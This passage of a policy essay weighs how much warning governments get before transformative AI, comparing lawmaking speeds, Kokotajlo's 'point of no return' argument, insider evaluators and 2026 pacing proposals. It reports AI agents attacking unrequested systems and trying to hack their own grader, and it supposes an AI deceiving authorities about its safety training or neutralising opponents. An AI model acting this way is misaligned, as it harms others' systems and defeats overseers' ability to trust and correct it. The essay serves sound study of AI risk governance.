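| Growth in total output | Last, about two years before a transformation if AI doubles yearly | Recovery from recession, tax cuts, data-centre construction |

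## Working out how much warning is usable

An early signal is useful only if people have time to act on it. The usable warning is the part of the gap that remains after they have noticed the change, agreed on a response and carried it out:

usable warning = length of gap − time to notice − time to decide − time to carry out

If the result is negative, the response comes too late. The capability gap is the one to use for safety and security, and the impact gap is the one to use for jobs and taxes.

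### A four-year gap and a fifteen-year gap

Past responses to AI give some idea of how long it takes to decide on a policy and carry it out. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began two years later, in August 2026. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal, so legislators had to write most of those rules partway through the legislative process. The power to enforce them began 44 months after ChatGPT appeared, even though a bill was already under way.

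California was much faster. A state senator introduced SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in January 2025. The governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. These dates slightly understate how long California took, because much of the debate had already taken place over an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, took even less time. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026, two months after employees of AI companies publicly asked the government to act. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

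The table assumes that people take a year to notice the change, whichever response they choose.

| Response | Notice | Decide | Carry out | Left of a 4-year gap | Left of a 15-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law at the pace of the EU AI Act | 12 months | 39 months | 24 months | None (27 months late) | 8 years 9 months |
| Law at the pace of California's SB 53 | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months | 2 years | 13 years |
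| Agreement at the pace of the White House accord | 12 months | 2 months | 4 months | 2 years 6 months | 13 years 6 months |

A government could use a fifteen-year gap to pass a law as slowly as the EU did, find its flaws and pass another. With only four years, it would have to rely on faster and usually weaker measures. Allowing one year for noticing is also optimistic for a government that waits for economic data. If AI takes five years to have a clear effect on national output, such a government would notice only after a four-year gap had ended.

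Nobody knows in advance how long the gap will be, so it is better to ask how likely a response is to come too late. Using Davidson's probabilities for the capability gap, that chance is 25 to 50 per cent for a response that takes two years in total, and 50 to 80 per cent for one at the EU's pace. Someone who wants to be 75 per cent sure of acting in time has only a year for all three steps.

The easiest way to save time is to make decisions before the signal arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing triggers in advance, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research. A legislature could then debate a law now and have it take effect when the trigger is met. The first trigger may be close. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027, though only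 on software tasks.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They accept that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time to help.

### The point of no return

The period in which warning is useful for safety may end well before AI transforms the economy. Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce the risk from AI, will probably come before growth in world output accelerates.

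The argument is that some AI abilities would speed up growth after a delay, while others could cause a point of no return after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. But a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single AI brilliant at strategy. Rival powers might also keep their best AI for themselves, in which case it would have little effect on trade.

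An AI with dangerous aims might succeed without force by convincing the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. When Kokotajlo wrote this, those people were a small group of researchers and bloggers. By 2026 they included the heads of large AI companies, which should make them harder to ignore.

People could also cause a point of no return using weaker AI. A company that dismissed the risks might use persuasive AI to win the argument about safety. Or such tools might damage public debate so badly that society could no longer agree on what to do.

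Kokotajlo's main historical example is the European conquest of other continents. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output did not start growing much faster until around 1850. An official in Asia or the Americas who had waited for that faster growth before responding would have been more than a century too late.

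One commenter replied that Europe's growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 per cent between 1700 and 1820. World population had grown by less than 0.1 per cent a year for most of history. On this view, anyone watching the leading countries would have seen the change coming.

Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought. I think he conceded slightly too much. The commenter's figures for Spain, which conquered much of the Americas, show population growth rising only from 0.11 per cent a year before 1500 to 0.13 per cent over the next two centuries. Few people would have taken that as a warning, and population is only a rough guide to output.

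Kokotajlo reports a different reply from Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return because companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier ones. A new system could then speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one exists. This is plausible for software, which firms can install quickly, but less so for factories and hospitals.

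Another commenter asked whether share prices would give an earlier signal. Kokotajlo thought AI companies' share prices were a significantly better guide than world output, though still not a great one. Investors might foresee large profits, but a point of no return needn't be profitable for anyone.

If Kokotajlo is right, the usable warning can be much shorter than the impact gap. Suppose AI takes fifteen years to transform growth, but the point of no return comes after six. A law at the EU's pace, which looked comfortably early in the table, takes six years and three months. It would therefore arrive three months too late, even though growth won't be transformed for almost another nine years.

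He also describes a case in which gradual growth wrongly suggests there is still time to act. A government and a technology company pool their computers and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to change the economy much. Output then grows gradually as costs fall. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, even though the point of no return passed near the beginning.

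### What companies see first

People outside AI companies mostly judge AI by the models on sale, but developers can test and use stronger models before releasing them. This delay adds to the time the public needs to notice a change. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead of the public ones has a horizon about 3.2 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, its horizon would be eight times as long. So the public's view becomes more out of date as progress speeds up, even if companies release models just as promptly.

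Holding a model back can also make it harder for the public to see what current AI can do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of its most advanced new models. A pause gives the company time to improve its safeguards, but if work continues internally, everyone else can only study an older model.

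Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and AI companies are best placed to measure it. Outsiders' estimates based on indirect signs will be far less reliable. But a company may not want to publish such figures alone, because they could help competitors or attract regulators' attention. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measures, or that governments arrange for companies to share the results.

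In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and METR began assessing Anthropic's work that autumn.

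Evaluators like these could save months because they can detect a worrying ability while a model is still in training. If they cut the time to notice it from twelve months to six, an agreement reached as quickly as the White House accord would leave three years of a four-year gap instead of two and a half. But the public gains this time only if evaluators can publish what they find, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment partly prevented that.

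Warning is also usable only if somebody acts on what insiders know. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator with a legal right to go straight to a regulator would be more useful than one who can only advise the company, whose executives can ignore the advice.

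### Concern, commitments and rules in 2026

Most Americans were worried about AI in 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can tell a pollster they are worried without giving anything up, so these results don't show that they would change their vote over AI or accept a slower economy.

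Concern from people inside the industry is stronger evidence, because they have more to lose. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

In his September essay, Amodei then gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

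Other developers supported the call, but White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers struggling to agree on how to balance safety and innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then signed the voluntary White House accord, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump described it as "morally binding", but Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

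Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were already accepting responsibility, according to Basu. If most of the government shares Sacks's view, the accord may delay stronger rules by making them seem unnecessary.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. Under one of those limits, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

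Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland. In that model, a 60-day wait after each AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

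Amodei argued that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In the simulation, each day of waiting delayed superintelligence by 2.6 days with the short wait and 2.1 days with the long one. If each extra day of waiting keeps adding less delay, companies would need to wait about six months or more after every model to delay superintelligence by a year. The simulation relies on uncertain forecasts, but the reason the waits have so little effect doesn't depend on its exact numbers.

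Critics have attacked the commitments for several reasons. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic is offering to slow to 85. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that the company proposing the rules is currently in the lead. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

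Amodei's answer to Häggström is that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. One company also gains little by waiting alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a substantial delay for Anthropic, but it gives a legislature very little time.

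Enforceable rules also exist, mostly at state level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to the news site The Paypers. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws mostly make companies disclose information, so they do more to help people notice problems sooner than to slow AI development.

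A company could treat New York's fine as a minor expense, but not the EU's. At its October run rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $1.6 billion for Anthropic, based on its estimated 2026 revenue of $53 billion.

The federal government had no comparable law, and a national AI policy framework from the White House (2026) was still a proposal in July. Lotz describes a continuing fight over whether federal law should override the states' rules. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead blocked state laws before passing strong rules of its own, it would undo some of what the country has already done with the warning it had.

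In 2026, concern led to commitments within about two months. But the California, New York and EU laws all began as bills in 2025 or earlier, before the events that alarmed Amodei. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. California's law took a year, which shows that legislatures can move faster than the comparison suggests, at least when a law mainly requires disclosure.

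### Whether a longer gap is safer

The main case for a longer gap is that people learn from weaker systems. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Using them to study the risks of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn much more from an extra year now.

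A longer gap also gives institutions time to practise. A regulator that has handled several minor incidents will know whom to call about the next one, and auditors will have learned which company records are worth reading. This experience is hard to get any other way, because no one can train for an incident involving a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

But people can also get used to danger. Amodei observed that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. If AI agents break into computer systems every few months for ten years without doing great harm, the public may come to see break-ins as a normal part of using software. A shorter gap between broadly useful AI and transformative AI would give people less time to get used to such incidents, but also less time to learn from each one.

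A long gap also gives more companies and countries time to catch up, which makes agreements harder to keep. Suppose each company has a 95 per cent chance of honouring an agreement to wait, independently of the others. The chance that all six signatories of the White House accord would honour it is then about 74 per cent, but the chance that all fifteen companies in a larger group would do so is only 46 per cent. In practice, one company's breach would tempt the others, so a large group might be even less reliable.

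The world may also be harder to govern by then. Kokotajlo associates a slow takeoff with a stranger, faster-changing world. A government dealing with mass unemployment, automated cyberattacks and widespread persuasive AI might take longer to make decisions. If each decision took two years longer, two of the extra years in a longer gap would be lost.

On balance, I think a longer gap is safer if governments use the early part to build their ability to respond. If the gap were six years instead of four, a law passed at the EU's pace would still arrive three months late, but a government that could act as fast as California did would have twice as much time left.
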